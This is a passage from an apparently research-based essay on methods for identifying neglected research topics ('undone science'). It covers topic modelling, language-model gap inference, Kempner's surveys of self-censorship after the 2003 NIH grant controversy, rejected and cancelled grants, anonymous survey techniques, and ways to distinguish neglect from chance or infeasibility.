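Fang and colleagues propose starting from a query. The user types a phrase, and the program retrieves matching documents and picks out words that are much more common in them than in the whole collection. It then keeps those words together in one topic while it fits the other topics, and splits that topic into subtopics. An analyst could use each unmatched parliamentary topic as a query. If the program still found hardly any papers, the case for a gap would be much stronger. An analyst could also define the subject beforehand and train a classifier to recognise it, as Markus, Gilardi and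 Stetsenko (2025) did in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* to find societal concerns in about 100,000 AI papers. Schmallenbach and colleagues also avoided letting an algorithm choose the topics, by using a language model to match papers to a fixed list of diseases.

The number of topics is largely a matter of judgement. Cassi and colleagues first tried 200 for the obesity papers, found the result too complicated to read and settled on 20. They suggest that 50 to 100 might be worth trying next. Klavans and Boyack argue for far more topics. About 10 million people currently publish research, and studies in the history and sociology of science suggest that a mature specialty has around 100 researchers, which implies roughly 100,000 topics in all of science. When Klavans and Boyack used 10,000 topics, the main papers in a single topic addressed several different problems.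 Their 91,726 topics average about 630 documents each. At that size, the obesity papers would form about 450 topics.

Using more topics makes a small literature easier to see but also creates more apparent gaps, because a demand that matched one broad topic may not closely match any of the narrow ones. An analyst can repeat the comparison with different numbers of topics, and with different methods, and give more weight to gaps that appear each time. Cassi and colleagues cite a comparison of eight ways of clustering the same papers. The results differed substantially but shared their main features.

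Gaps that appear over time also need careful interpretation. Klavans and Boyack report that when they built a separate map for each year from papers cited together, about 44 percent of research fronts had no successor in the next year's map. Topics built from direct citations over ten years or more were much more stable, so many of the apparent endings came from the mapping method rather than from scientists abandoning the topics.

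All these methods also treat a paper that is missing from the database as a paper that nobody wrote. Klavans and Boyack describe a study of rice research in which a specialist agricultural database held well over twice as many documents as the large general ones. The difference was especially large for plant nutrition and plant protection. Someone who relied on a general database could easily report a gap in research on protecting rice plants when the database had just left out the relevant papers.

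In papers that the database Scopus indexed between 1996 and 2014, 45 percent of references were to items that Scopus did not index. Some were presumably older papers, but others would be books, reports and journals that the database does not cover. Cassi and colleagues warn that their own databases may exclude relevant social science and work from poorer countries. They also had to discard about 9 percent of the papers from their original searches because these had no abstract. LDA groups words that occur together, so it would tend to put French papers into a French topic instead of with English papers on the same subject. Research can also be hard to find because of how people describe it, for instance when applicants remove sensitive words from their proposals.

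### Gaps that authors state

Scientists often state in their papers what they do not know, so analysts can search for these statements instead of inferring gaps from topics. Boguslav, Salem and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and classifying goals for scientific knowledge*, call them statements of ignorance, such as a sentence saying that the exact function of a protein is unknown. Searching for words like "unknown" or "contradictory" is not enough, because a statistician may call a quantity in an equation unknown, and an author may call yin and yang contradictory without describing a scientific controversy.

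Boguslav and colleagues therefore had people mark up statements of ignorance in 60 papers on nutrition in pregnancy. Two annotators worked separately on each batch, and their agreement was above 80 percent. Classifiers trained on these annotations reached $F_1$ scores above 0.80. The $F_1$ score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of real statements that a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are real. *Revealing and Exploring the Literature's Known Unknowns* (Boguslav, 2023) extended the marked-up collection to 91 papers and applied improved classifiers to 1,552 more. This produced an "ignorance-base", a searchable collection of statements of ignorance linked to the biological concepts they mention.

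Just over half of its 327,724 sentences contained a sign of ignorance, but such a sign does not always indicate an open question. Boguslav's categories also cover findings that are largely understood and relations between variables that remain indefinite. Even the word "reported" can count as a sign of incomplete understanding. *RecSOI* (Bibal, Salem and colleagues, 2024) looked for statements that could start a new research project, and treated only five categories as relevant: full unknowns, explicit questions, problems, future work and predictions. The corresponding categories account for about 12 percent of the signs of ignorance in Boguslav's hand-marked papers, and full unknowns alone for under 2 percent.

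To find promising questions about vitamin D, Boguslav compared statements of ignorance that mentioned the vitamin with all sentences that mentioned it. Concepts including the immune system and brain development were unusually common in the statements of ignorance. The papers ended in 2018, and Boguslav found that later review articles also named these areas as needing work. This suggests that the method can identify questions that scientists go on to discuss. It does not show that the questions were neglected, and the later attention is some evidence that they were not.

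Stated gaps are ones that researchers already see, which Robert Merton called "specified ignorance," and they must also be ones that researchers are willing to mention in print. The number of stated gaps usually rises with the number of papers on a subject, and a subject that nobody studies has none. Ranking topics by their number of stated gaps could therefore put the most-studied topics first. It is more useful to look for a gap that authors have stated repeatedly over many years and then count the studies that tried to fill it.

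Large language models can also infer gaps that authors leave unstated. Salem, White and colleagues (2025), in *GAPMAP*, give the example of a compound that improves a biological marker in mice. If the marker is a poor guide to patients' health, then it is unknown whether the compound helps patients. They tested such inferences on 212 biomedical paragraphs that ended with a suggestion for future research, hiding the ending and asking models to supply the gap. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded on 84 percent of the paragraphs, though a model could propose several gaps for each paragraph and needed only one to match the hidden ending. Because somebody had already noticed and written down these gaps, the test could not show whether a model can find gaps that everyone has missed.

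In a second test, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, inferred gaps from whole papers, and 18 of the papers' authors judged those gaps. About 83 percent agreed that the gaps were real, but only 56 percent fully agreed that the questions were still open. A single paper does not show what other researchers have found since. The authors also rejected 35 percent of the studies the model proposed, mostly because they were not feasible, for example for lack of money or technology.

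Checking gaps against other papers should help filter out questions that have already been answered. *SGHA* (2026) describes a program that looks for gaps across a set of machine learning papers and has a language model classify each one as trivial, known and open, known and solved, or novel (visible only by reading several papers together). The program discards the trivial and solved gaps. The model is instructed to expect most gaps to be trivial, because "method X can fail" is true of every method and doesn't give researchers a question to study.

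Experts have to judge the value of a proposed gap, because it can't be checked like a citation. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), three AI tools reviewed research on the Spanish plume, a flow of warm air from Spain that can bring thunderstorms to north-western Europe. An expert reviewer complained that all three listed gaps in subjects much broader than the plume. Anthropic's Claude stayed closest to the topic and was the only one to explain where its gaps came from. It had inferred some of them from what the articles did not contain, such as trends in the number of plumes and checks on the accuracy of forecasts.

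That last list is closer to undone science than a collection of stated gaps, because it includes things the articles may never mention. But it depends on a standard for what research on a weather pattern should cover. This standard comes from the model's training, and readers cannot inspect it as they can inspect 222 parliamentary questions.

### Combinations that nobody has studied

Analysts can also look for concepts that researchers have studied separately but never together. A list of 1,000 concepts has 499,500 possible pairs, most of which are not worth examining, so the hard part is ranking them.

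Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, treated biomedical chemistry as a network in which published findings link one chemical to another. They used millions of papers and patents from 30 years to estimate how researchers choose the next link to study. Researchers mostly built up knowledge around molecules that were already important, much as geneticists return to the best-known genes, and their choices became more conservative over time. Rzhetsky and colleagues then simulated thousands of other strategies on part of the network and found that taking more risks and publishing failed experiments would have revealed a mature network considerably faster. Because the simulations had to use links that researchers did eventually publish, they measure how slowly those links were found and give little evidence about which missing links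 are worth pursuing.

In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, Sourati and Evans (2023) predicted particular combinations, such as a material and a property, using the content of papers and information about who wrote them. Somebody is more likely to discover that a material has a certain property if people who work on the material are well connected to people who study the property. Sourati and Evans trained their model on older papers and checked its predictions against later ones. Adding the information about authors improved predictions by up to 400 percent over models that used content alone, especially where the literature was sparse.

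Combinations that the method predicted successfully are poor candidates for undone science, because researchers went on to study them without any help. Sourati and Evans therefore also ran the method in reverse to find "alien" hypotheses, which are combinations that seem scientifically promising but that researchers are unlikely to think of. They could not validate these hypotheses against later papers, since few researchers are expected to pursue them soon, so they used independent theoretical scores, such as calculations of a material's physical properties. These scores can suggest that a neglected combination would work, but they don't show whether anyone has a reason to want it.

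## Collecting the projects that researchers abandoned or never proposed

Researchers wanted to do some of the missing studies, and perhaps even planned them, before giving up. An analyst who counts papers and grants can't distinguish these from studies that nobody ever thought of. Suppose two topics have no papers. Nobody has considered the first, while twelve people have drafted proposals on the second and put them away after a colleague received threats. The analyst can tell the topics apart only by finding the drafts or the people who wrote them.

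An abandoned project also has a person to interview, a rough date and often a reason, so it can help explain a gap as well as reveal one. But much of the evidence is private, and the people who have it may not want to share it.

### Where projects stop

A project can stop at any point between the idea and the published paper, and what it leaves behind depends on how far it got.

| Where the project stops | What remains | Who has it |
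|---|---|---|
| Before a proposal | Memories, notes, emails, perhaps a draft | The researcher |
| After a proposal, without funding | The application, its scores and the reviewers' comments | The funder and the applicant |
| After funding, before completion | Grant records, ethics approvals, trial registrations, partial data | The funder, the university, public databases |
| After completion, before publication | Data, final reports, manuscripts, rejection letters | The researcher, the funder, the journal |

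Most projects probably end at the earliest stage, where records are thinnest. Later records are fuller, but outsiders often cannot see them. Funders keep the applications they reject, companies (including AI developers) keep the files of projects they cancel, and journals keep the papers they turn down. In *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) wrote that they knew of only one journal, *Meta-Psychology*, that shares its reviews of rejected papers.

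### What researchers learn not to study

In 2002 and 2003, Joanna Kempner and colleagues interviewed researchers at prestigious American universities about "forbidden knowledge", meaning research that scientists decide against because it seems taboo, too contentious or politically sensitive. They held ten pilot interviews and then 41 in-depth ones, and published the results in *Science* in 2005. Frickel and colleagues, who describe the interviews, treat forbidden knowledge as a type of negative knowledge. The researchers interviewed worked in neuroscience, microbiology, industrial and organisational psychology, sociology, and drug and alcohol research. Kempner and colleagues chose these fields to find the range of experiences, so the interviews cannot be used to estimate how common any one experience is.

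Researchers avoided some work because of formal rules, but more often because of unwritten limits, which they had discovered when someone attacked their own work or a colleague's. Others in the field then took the attack as a warning. Scientists who used animals told of colleagues who had received razor blades in envelopes, and one scientist refused to work with primates and used only animals such as mice and fruit flies. Alcohol researchers wanted to run trials that teach people with alcoholism to drink in moderation, but thought this was politically impossible because Alcoholics Anonymous had so successfully defined treatment as lifelong abstinence. Several drug and alcohol researchers were very unwilling to study the health benefits of handing out clean needles or free condoms.

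An analyst can turn researchers' accounts of projects they abandoned or never proposed into specific searches, such as one for American trials of controlled drinking. Counting attacks on researchers would not be enough, because one attack can stop projects in laboratories that nobody has threatened.

### The grants that Congress questioned

Kempner then used a political dispute to estimate how often researchers drop work. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by two votes. In October, Republicans in Congress asked the NIH's director to justify those five grants and five others. A committee aide then sent the NIH the wrong document, which listed more than 250 grants and 157 researchers, mostly in research on sexual behaviour, drug use and HIV.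 The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and withdrew none.

In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) could therefore define the exact population, the 162 researchers whose grants came up in the dispute. She interviewed 30 of them in 2005 and 2006 and used their answers to design a survey. She sent it to all 162, and 82 completed it.

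| Reported response to the controversy | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed sensitive words from later NIH applications | 51% |
| Reframed studies to make them less sensitive | 7% |
| Dropped studies or chose not to renew them | 17% |
| Became more likely to seek funding outside the NIH | 25% |
| Changed job, left the country or left academic research | 5% |

The most important figure for undone science is the 17 percent, or about 14 people, who eliminated entire topics. In the abstract, Kempner puts this share at a quarter, but the text reaches 24 percent only by adding the 7 percent who reframed their studies. One interviewee's team had written a proposal on men who have sex with men and received the reviewers' comments, but then "kind of sat on" the revision. Researchers also avoided studying abortion, emergency contraception, condom use, childhood sexual abuse and the sexual health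 of adolescents, among other topics.

Most respondents (71 percent) agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect, but only 34 percent thought it had reduced their own chances of NIH funding. Kempner's explanation is that they had already censored their applications and expected this to protect their chances. All but eight had applied to the NIH again. Ten percent felt pride when they learned they were on the list, and another 37 percent felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger.

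Of the 162 researchers, 80 did not reply. If none of them dropped a study, the true share of researchers who did is 9 percent (14 of 162), and if all of them did, it is 58 percent. Three people declined to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, so the most frightened researchers are probably underrepresented. Eight others were enthusiastic about the study.

The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. Scientists often drop studies, and Kempner did not survey similar researchers who were unaffected by the controversy. She counted a change as self-censorship only if the researcher attributed it to the controversy. This excludes ordinary changes of direction but relies on people knowing their own reasons. Kempner therefore states that the study cannot show that the controversy caused the self-censorship.

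### Reworded proposals and false absences

Most of the researchers assumed that the coalition had found their grants by searching the NIH's public database for keywords. Many therefore deleted terms such as "gay", "AIDS", "sex workers" and "needle-exchange", often on the advice of NIH staff. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'".

An analyst who searches the same database for undone science will then find false absences. Suppose 100 grants mention sex workers. After a controversy, 17 of the researchers stop this work, 51 continue it under other names and 32 change nothing. (The first two numbers are based on Kempner's percentages, assuming that nobody did both.) A keyword search now finds only 32 grants, so research appears to have fallen by 68 percent, four times the real decline. Topic models can produce the same error. Kempner could not use keyword searches to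 check whether funding for sexuality research had fallen.

Analysts can ask researchers which substitutes they use for sensitive terms and search for those too, although "women at risk" would also bring up studies of heart disease. They can also use a grant's number to find papers that acknowledge it, since authors may describe the subject more openly once the money is spent. If the funder will share the full research plan, it is better evidence than the title and abstract.

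Sometimes the new wording reflects a real change in the study. A few researchers told Kempner that NIH staff had recommended changing more than the wording, and one thought that following the advice could mean "doing a different project". To tell a disguised study from a different one, an analyst has to compare whom the study recruits and what it measures, as well as how the proposal describes it.

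### Surveys that do not ask about projects

Many surveys of self-censorship ask about opinions. Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, invited 4,603 professors to take an anonymous survey, and 470 replied. The survey presented ten controversial statements, for example that men and women have different psychological characteristics because of evolution. On scales from 0 to 100, the professors rated how confident they were that each statement was true, how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs in a professional setting, and whether scholars should be discouraged from testing it.

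Average reluctance to speak ranged from 26 to 50 across the ten statements. For nine of them, professors who were more confident that the statement was true were also more reluctant to speak. But a professor who keeps quiet at a conference may still run the study, or may never have wanted to run it. Support for discouraging research was low, with averages between 6 and 23.

The survey is more useful for deciding whom to sample. Professors who probably had tenure were about as reluctant as the others (averages of 40.0 and 40.6), so a search for abandoned projects should not be limited to people with insecure jobs. The 2023 article on censorship cites a national survey in which 34 percent of American faculty said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research. This measure is closer to undone science, but it doesn't show whether they gave in.

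Another approach is to ask scientists what they would do with more freedom. Fast Grants, an emergency programme for COVID-19 research, made over 260 grants in 2020. a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* describes a survey of recipients in which 78 percent said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. Sixty-two percent said they would work outside their usual field, and 44 percent said they would pursue more hypotheses that others consider unlikely.

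These percentages may well be too high. Everyone surveyed had won a grant from a programme that offered an alternative to slow, conventional funding, and it is easy to say you would be bolder when you don't have to act on it. The article does not give the number of respondents. Sixty-four percent also said that their COVID-19 work would not have happened without the grant, but the programme's founders think it quite possible that most would eventually have found the money elsewhere.

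Evidence about what scientists do suggests that they are harder to redirect. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2020) quotes the abstract of a study by Kyle Myers, who used NIH data to estimate how scientists respond to funding for particular topics. Getting scientists to change topic even slightly took substantial funding. Both results could be right if scientists want to change direction but find it expensive, or want to choose the new direction themselves. It would help to ask the Fast Grants recipients for the title of the study they would start first and whether they had already drafted a proposal.

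### Rejected applications

Once researchers have submitted a proposal, analysts can use the funder's files instead of relying on people's memories. *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues, 2019) examined 157,549 funded and unfunded applications for the NIH's R01 research grants from 2011 to 2015, using software to sort them into 150 topics by their wording. The success rate ranged from 7.5 percent for a topic with the typical words "ovary", "fertility" and "reproductive" to 28.7 percent for one about smell. An analyst who saw only the funded grants could not tell whether a topic had few grants because few scientists applied or because the NIH rejected many applications. The files show that scientists wanted to do the fertility research and that the NIH rejected 92.5 percent of the applications on that topic.

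The rejected proposals may have been weak. Hoppe and colleagues found that papers from funded projects in the least successful topics were typically more influential, judging by citations, than those in the most successful. This counts against the idea that the unsuccessful topics are scientifically poor. It is weaker evidence about the rejected proposals, because a funder that accepts only one application in thirteen should end up funding unusually good ones.

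Hoppe and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why Black scientists win fewer NIH grants. Black applicants more often proposed research on communities and health disparities, topics that tended to have lower success rates. Among applications that reviewers discussed in full, topic accounted for about 21 percent of the remaining funding gap. Hoppe and colleagues suggested that reviewers prefer some topics to others.

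*Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the 96,697 first-time applications and reached a different conclusion. The NIH's institutes fund research separately, and the share of applications they funded ranged from about 6 to 15 percent. Applications on the topics that Black applicants favoured got similar reviews to other applications but more often went to institutes that funded a small share. After adjusting for this, Lauer and colleagues found that these topics were no longer at a disadvantage.

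Differences between institutes' funding rates may also partly explain the result for the fertility topic. Fertility research usually belongs to the child health institute, which funded 6.2 percent of first-time applications, and research on smell usually belongs to the institute for deafness and communication disorders, which funded 12.3 percent. The institutes' rates differ twofold, while the topics' rates differ almost fourfold, although the topic figures also include resubmissions and renewals. The studies go undone whether reviewers or budgets are responsible, but changing the reviewers will not help much if the institute lacks money.

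The NIH's files also contain something close to a list of abandoned projects. Applicants have 37 months to revise and resubmit an unfunded proposal, and the NIH receives 98 percent of resubmissions within 24 months. Hoppe and colleagues found that white applicants resubmitted 43 percent of their unfunded new proposals and Black applicants 37 percent, a difference that was no longer statistically significant among proposals with similar scores. Well over half of the proposals were never resubmitted. Some of these applicants will have found another funder or turned the idea into a new application, and an analyst could contact them to check.

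### Grants that the government cancelled

In 2025 the US government terminated or froze more than 7,800 grants from the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), according to a *Nature* figure cited in SciPinion's *Whose Money Would You Take?*. Grant Witness tracks these grants by combining reports from affected researchers with government databases. It lists each grant's official number, status and estimated unspent money. Its *NIH Report for Week of Mar 16, 2026* (2026) lists $518 million in lost funding, and its *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) lists $693 million.

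These projects had already won funding, so they did not stop because they failed to convince reviewers. The register also records dates, so nobody has to recall them. But researchers who lose a grant may not abandon the project, because they may find other money or get the grant back. The newly identified disruptions that Scott and Ross (2026) reported in *NIH data updates* included 151 grants that the NIH had reinstated, 110 that it had frozen, and only 17 additional terminations. Reinstatement may not restart the work either. In *Updates, May 12, 2025* (2025), Grant Witness could not confirm that all researchers with reinstated grants were able to draw the money. Official lists also contain errors. One that the NSF published in May 2025 included more than 90 grants that it had terminated after their end dates.

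How much of a project remains undone also depends on when its funding stopped. GHTC, a coalition that promotes global health research, has documented some of the projects that lost American funding in 2025. One was a nearly complete study of COVID-19 in children with weakened immune systems, and another was an HIV vaccine trial in several African countries that was weeks from starting. Someone may still be able to analyse the data from the children's study, but the vaccine trial had not produced any.

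It can be hard to establish why a grant was terminated. The NSF's cuts targeted research on diversity and inclusion, environmental justice and misinformation, according to Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* (2025). Grant Witness therefore marks NIH grants that contain words the administration reportedly used to select them, but it does not know whether officials chose grants this way. Some matches are accidental, such as "trans" in "transcription". Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* describes a terminated grant that mentioned the "diversity" of cells, though why it was terminated is unclear. That article and The Hechinger Report's *Research Funding Cuts* both use Grant Witness data, so neither independently confirms its figures.

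Registers like this also miss researchers who give up before a funder can stop them. A register of terminations in the 2003 controversy would have been empty, although about 14 of Kempner's respondents dropped studies or did not renew them.

### Whom to ask and what to ask them

Nobody has a complete list of abandoned projects, so a survey has to start from a list of people, which should date from before the event that may have driven them away. Suppose 100 people worked on a topic and 20 have since left research, 15 of them after dropping the topic. Of the 80 who stayed, 8 dropped it. A survey of current researchers would find that 10 percent dropped the topic, but the true figure is 23 percent. Kempner's population was fixed in 2003, so she could still hear from a person who wrote that the controversy "ended my research career". But everyone in that population had already won an NIH grant.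 Students and junior researchers may give up a topic before anyone knows they are interested in it, so they need a separate sample, perhaps from old lists of doctoral students or conference participants.

The wording of the questions matters too. Kempner's interviewers asked, "How did this controversy change the way that you did research?", which implies that it did. It is safer to ask researchers to list every project they seriously considered in the past three years but did not finish, and then to ask how far each one got, when it stopped and why. The possible reasons should include ordinary ones, such as a better idea, a disappointing pilot study or a colleague who moved away. Questions about political pressure can come last. A comparison group in a less controversial field should get the same questions.

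The survey also has to count the projects that people pursued. If researchers considered 100 projects on topic A and dropped 10, and considered 8 on topic B and dropped 5, A has more abandoned projects but B has a much higher rate of abandonment. Several people may also have dropped the same study, in which case their reports describe a single gap. Patients, residents or other potential users should see the list and say which of the dropped studies they would want.

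### Protecting the people who answer

In a small field, a two-sentence description of a study can identify the person who planned it, even if names are removed. An independent organisation can keep the original answers and publish only broad topics. Clark and colleagues promised to remove demographic details and written comments from the data they released. They suggest that unmarked paper questionnaires, returned in sealed envelopes at a conference, might reassure professors more than an online survey.

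Randomised response protects people even from whoever runs the survey. Suppose that 300 researchers answer the question "Have you dropped a study for fear of the reaction to it?" Each of them first rolls a die in private. Those who roll a 1 must answer yes, those who roll a 6 must answer no, and the rest tell the truth. A yes therefore proves nothing about any one person. If $\pi$ is the true share who dropped a study and $\lambda$ is the share who answer yes, then

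$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{2}{3}\pi, \qquad \pi = \frac{\lambda - 1/6}{2/3}.$$

If 90 people answer yes, about 50 of them do so because of the die. The other 40 come from the roughly 200 people who answered truthfully, so the estimate is 20 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 28 percent. If everyone answered honestly, a direct question would give the same precision with about a third as many people.

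A list experiment also hides individual answers, but it is easier to explain than randomized response with a die. The analyst randomly divides the researchers into two groups and gives one group four harmless statements, such as "I have changed universities". The other group gets the same four plus "I have dropped a study for fear of the reaction to it". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the average is 1.9 in the first group and 2.1 in the second, about 20 percent have dropped a study for this reason. The estimate is usually even less precise than one from randomized response. If the number of harmless statements that apply has a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error with 300 people is about 24 percentage points, so a result of 20 percent would be statistically indistinguishable from zero. Anyone who answers "five" also reveals that they have dropped a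 study, so the four harmless statements should rarely all be true of the same person.

Both methods estimate how many people dropped a study, but they don't identify the studies. To list them, an analyst still needs some researchers willing to describe their projects. The anonymous estimate helps show how incomplete that list is. If an estimated 60 researchers dropped work and only 12 describe a project, most of the dropped studies are still unknown.

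### Checking the stories

Researchers misremember when and why they stopped a project. Kempner's respondents were describing events from two or three years earlier, and had since applied for grants, winning some and losing others. Some consulted their saved correspondence. An analyst can ask everyone for evidence of this kind, such as a dated draft, an application number, an ethics submission or an email to a co-author, and report the documented cases separately from those that rest only on memory. Ideas that were never written down will mostly rest on memory, so leaving out the undocumented cases would remove the projects that other methods miss.

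Dates can rule out some explanations. If a researcher says a controversy in October ended a project but last edited the proposal in March, something else may have stopped it. Reviewers' scores help too. Applicants are more likely to resubmit proposals that scored well, so a poor score may explain why a researcher gave up, but one who abandoned a proposal with an excellent score probably had another reason.

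Self-justification can also distort researchers' accounts, making self-censorship look either more or less common than it is. Blaming politics for a rejection is more comfortable than admitting that the proposal was weak, and Clark and colleagues (2023) point out that scientists whose work deserved rejection may sincerely believe that someone censored it. Others play down the pressure; most of Kempner's respondents who reworded their applications called the changes cosmetic.

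The official reason for a rejection may be unreliable. Clark, Jussim and colleagues describe an experiment in which ethics boards were more likely to reject proposals to study discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. The boards cited problems such as small samples, but applied these objections inconsistently. An analyst who relied on the rejection letters would have concluded that the boards rejected the proposals because of their methods.

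A survey can avoid many of the problems with memory by starting before researchers abandon their projects. Each year, researchers would deposit a sealed list of the studies they hoped to propose, and a year later they would mark which ones they had submitted, changed or dropped. They would write each list before they had any decisions to justify, and it would stay on file even if they left the field.

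## Telling systematic neglect from chance, difficulty and good judgement

A topic may have few papers because funders and institutions steer researchers away from it. But researchers may also have had an unlucky year or filed their work under another name for the topic, and some questions are impossible to answer or not worth the money. Before calling a gap systematic neglect, an analyst has to look for evidence that distinguishes between these explanations.

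| Rival explanation | Where to look | What would point to neglect instead |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The next period of the same length | The topic stays empty |
| Misclassification | Searches under other names, a sample of papers, a second source for the yardstick | The gap is still there |
| Unpublished work | Trial registers, regulators' files, company documents | Nobody has finished a study and kept it private |
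| Too new a question | Other questions that arose at the same time | Those questions already have studies |
| Unanswerable question | A written plan for the study, with methods and costs | Specialists think the plan would work, but nobody pays for it |
| Low expected value | Ratings by people who don't know whose interests the answer would serve | They rate the research as highly as work that funders support |
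| Deliberate restraint | The stated danger and the studies it covers | Harmless studies of the topic are missing too |

### Topics that are empty by luck

Suppose a yardstick implies that a topic should yield $\lambda$ papers in five years, and that papers appear independently of one another. The Poisson model, the standard description of such random counts, gives the probability of seeing exactly $k$ papers as

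$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}.$$

If a topic is expected to yield 3 papers, the probability that it yields none is $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05. Among 100 such topics, about 5 will be empty by chance, so finding five empty topics is not evidence of systematic neglect.

The number of empty topics is more informative. Luck alone would leave 12 or more of the 100 topics empty less than once in 200 tries, so 12 empty topics would be good evidence of another cause. It would still be unclear which topics that cause affected, since about five of the 12 could be empty by luck. Waiting another five years would help. A topic that was empty by luck has only a 5 percent chance of staying empty, so nearly all such topics should no longer be empty by then.

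But papers are rarely independent, because one project often produces several. If each project yields three papers, a topic expected to have three papers is expected to have only one project, and the probability that it has none rises to $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. Chance alone would then leave about 37 of the 100 topics without papers. Counting projects instead of papers avoids the mistake of treating papers from the same project as independent.

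### Research that exists but doesn't show up

Misclassification can affect either side of the comparison. Reworded grant proposals hide research on a topic, while a wrong count of deaths distorts the benchmark for that research. Reading a random sample of the papers that a program filed elsewhere is a partial check for hidden research. If 1 percent of those papers were really about the missing topic, an analyst who read 300 by hand would expect to find 3 and would have only a 5 percent chance of finding none. Finding none therefore suggests that the true share is below 1 percent. But 1 percent of 10,000 papers is still 100 papers, so for small topics, searching under several names is usually more revealing.

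Unpublished studies are harder to find. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research, described 19 industry-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain, seven of which the sponsors never published. Bero also reported that internal documents show companies were late to publish studies of how perfluorinated chemicals affect human health. A count of papers would have shown a gap in both cases, even though someone had done the work. Patients and residents are no better off than if the research did not exist, but they need the existing results disclosed more than they need a grant for new research.

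### Undoable science

Some research is missing because nobody could carry it out. Jeff Howard calls this "undoable science" in his study of the chlorine controversy, one of four studies that Frickel and colleagues bring together. Howard interviewed 27 people, including regulators, campaigners and industrial chemists, and analysed documents from both sides.

American and Canadian regulators restricted chlorinated chemicals one at a time, after research had shown that each one was harmful. Critics replied that scientists could not check them all, because there were tens and perhaps hundreds of thousands of chlorinated industrial substances, by-products and breakdown products, far more than anyone had the money or technical means to assess. At a hypothetical rate of 100 thorough assessments a year, 50,000 substances would take 500 years. The International Joint Commission added that manufacturers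 cannot precisely predict or control which by-products their processes create.

Counting studies per chemical would reveal an enormous gap here that no realistic budget could close. But other missing research in the same controversy was feasible. Chemists could have worked systematically on chlorine-free alternatives, though they would have needed more money and many more specialists. Campaigners also wanted industry to identify chlorinated chemicals that were irreplaceable and safe. Howard considers this feasible and affordable, because presumably few substances would need evaluation. An analyst who groups all this as "chlorine research" cannot tell which of the missing studies were feasible.

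Whether research is undoable can also depend on how much of it a rule requires. The Commission wanted regulators to treat chlorinated substances as a class and presume them dangerous, which would have let them act without testing every one. The Chlorine Chemistry Council, an industry group, objected that a chemical's effects depend on its own physical and chemical characteristics. Each side could cite a treaty signed in 2001 in its favor. All twelve substances the treaty set out to eliminate were chlorinated, but negotiators selected each one for its own well-documented properties.

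The best way to tell neglect from difficulty is to ask for a concrete study plan, then separate the obstacles that money could remove from those it could not. A shortage of trained chemists may itself result from neglect, but an inability to predict what comes out of a reactor is a scientific obstacle.

### Research that may not be worth doing

A funder can also decline to fund a question because answering it would cost more than the answer is worth. The dispute over proportional funding shows that a large burden of disease does not settle whether a study is worth its cost. Ratings are more useful if the assessors see the whole plan and its price but do not know who would gain or lose from the result. Existing studies can also help, though the few proposals that won funding may have been better than those that did not.

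Deliberate restraint is the hardest explanation to separate from neglect, because both leave the same evidence. If a government refuses to fund experiments that would make a virus more contagious, the gap will last for years, and official documents will show that the government caused it. Restraint differs from neglect in its scope. A rule based on danger should stop the dangerous experiments but allow harmless work, such as counting natural infections. If officials block the harmless work as well, danger is a poor explanation.

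### Comparing funders with different interests

If someone's interests cause a gap, it should be wider in research funded by people who have those interests. A 2018 review led by Alice Fabbri found 36 articles on industry sponsorship and research agendas, according to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018). In 19 of them, companies tended to favour questions about products, processes or activities they could sell. Another seven analysed internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, and ten examined researchers' experiences and opinions.

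Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues (2017) made such a comparison in *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, classifying 213 randomised trials of nutrition and obesity by topic and source of funding. Two-thirds of the trials sponsored by the food industry manipulated specific nutrients, which a company can add to a product or remove from it. According to the abstract, 33.1 percent of industry-funded trials addressed dietary behaviours, compared with 66.9 percent of the others. These figures add up to 100, so they may instead be each group's share of all the behaviour trials. In that case, 33.1 percent is what one would expect if industry had funded a third of all the trials. The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.002), but its size is uncertain.

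The same data contain gaps that sponsorship does not easily explain. Only about two of the trials (0.9 percent) tested a whole dietary pattern. How processed the food was also received little attention in trials from every source of funding. If public funders and companies neglect a topic equally, the companies' commercial interest cannot fully explain the neglect unless it also influences the public funders. Trials of a whole diet may be rare because they are harder to run.

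A difference between funders also does not prove that any research is missing. Suppose public funders pay for 100 nutrition trials, 30 of them on dietary patterns, and a company then pays for 100 trials of vitamins. The share on dietary patterns falls from 30 to 15 percent, but there are still 30 trials. The company has caused a gap only if its money drew researchers away from other work. According to the University of Sydney's account, researchers with industry funding tended to move towards applied, commercial work, which suggests this can happen. But *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some analyses have found no significant skew in academic agendas, and that researchers may not notice outside influences when interviewers ask about them.

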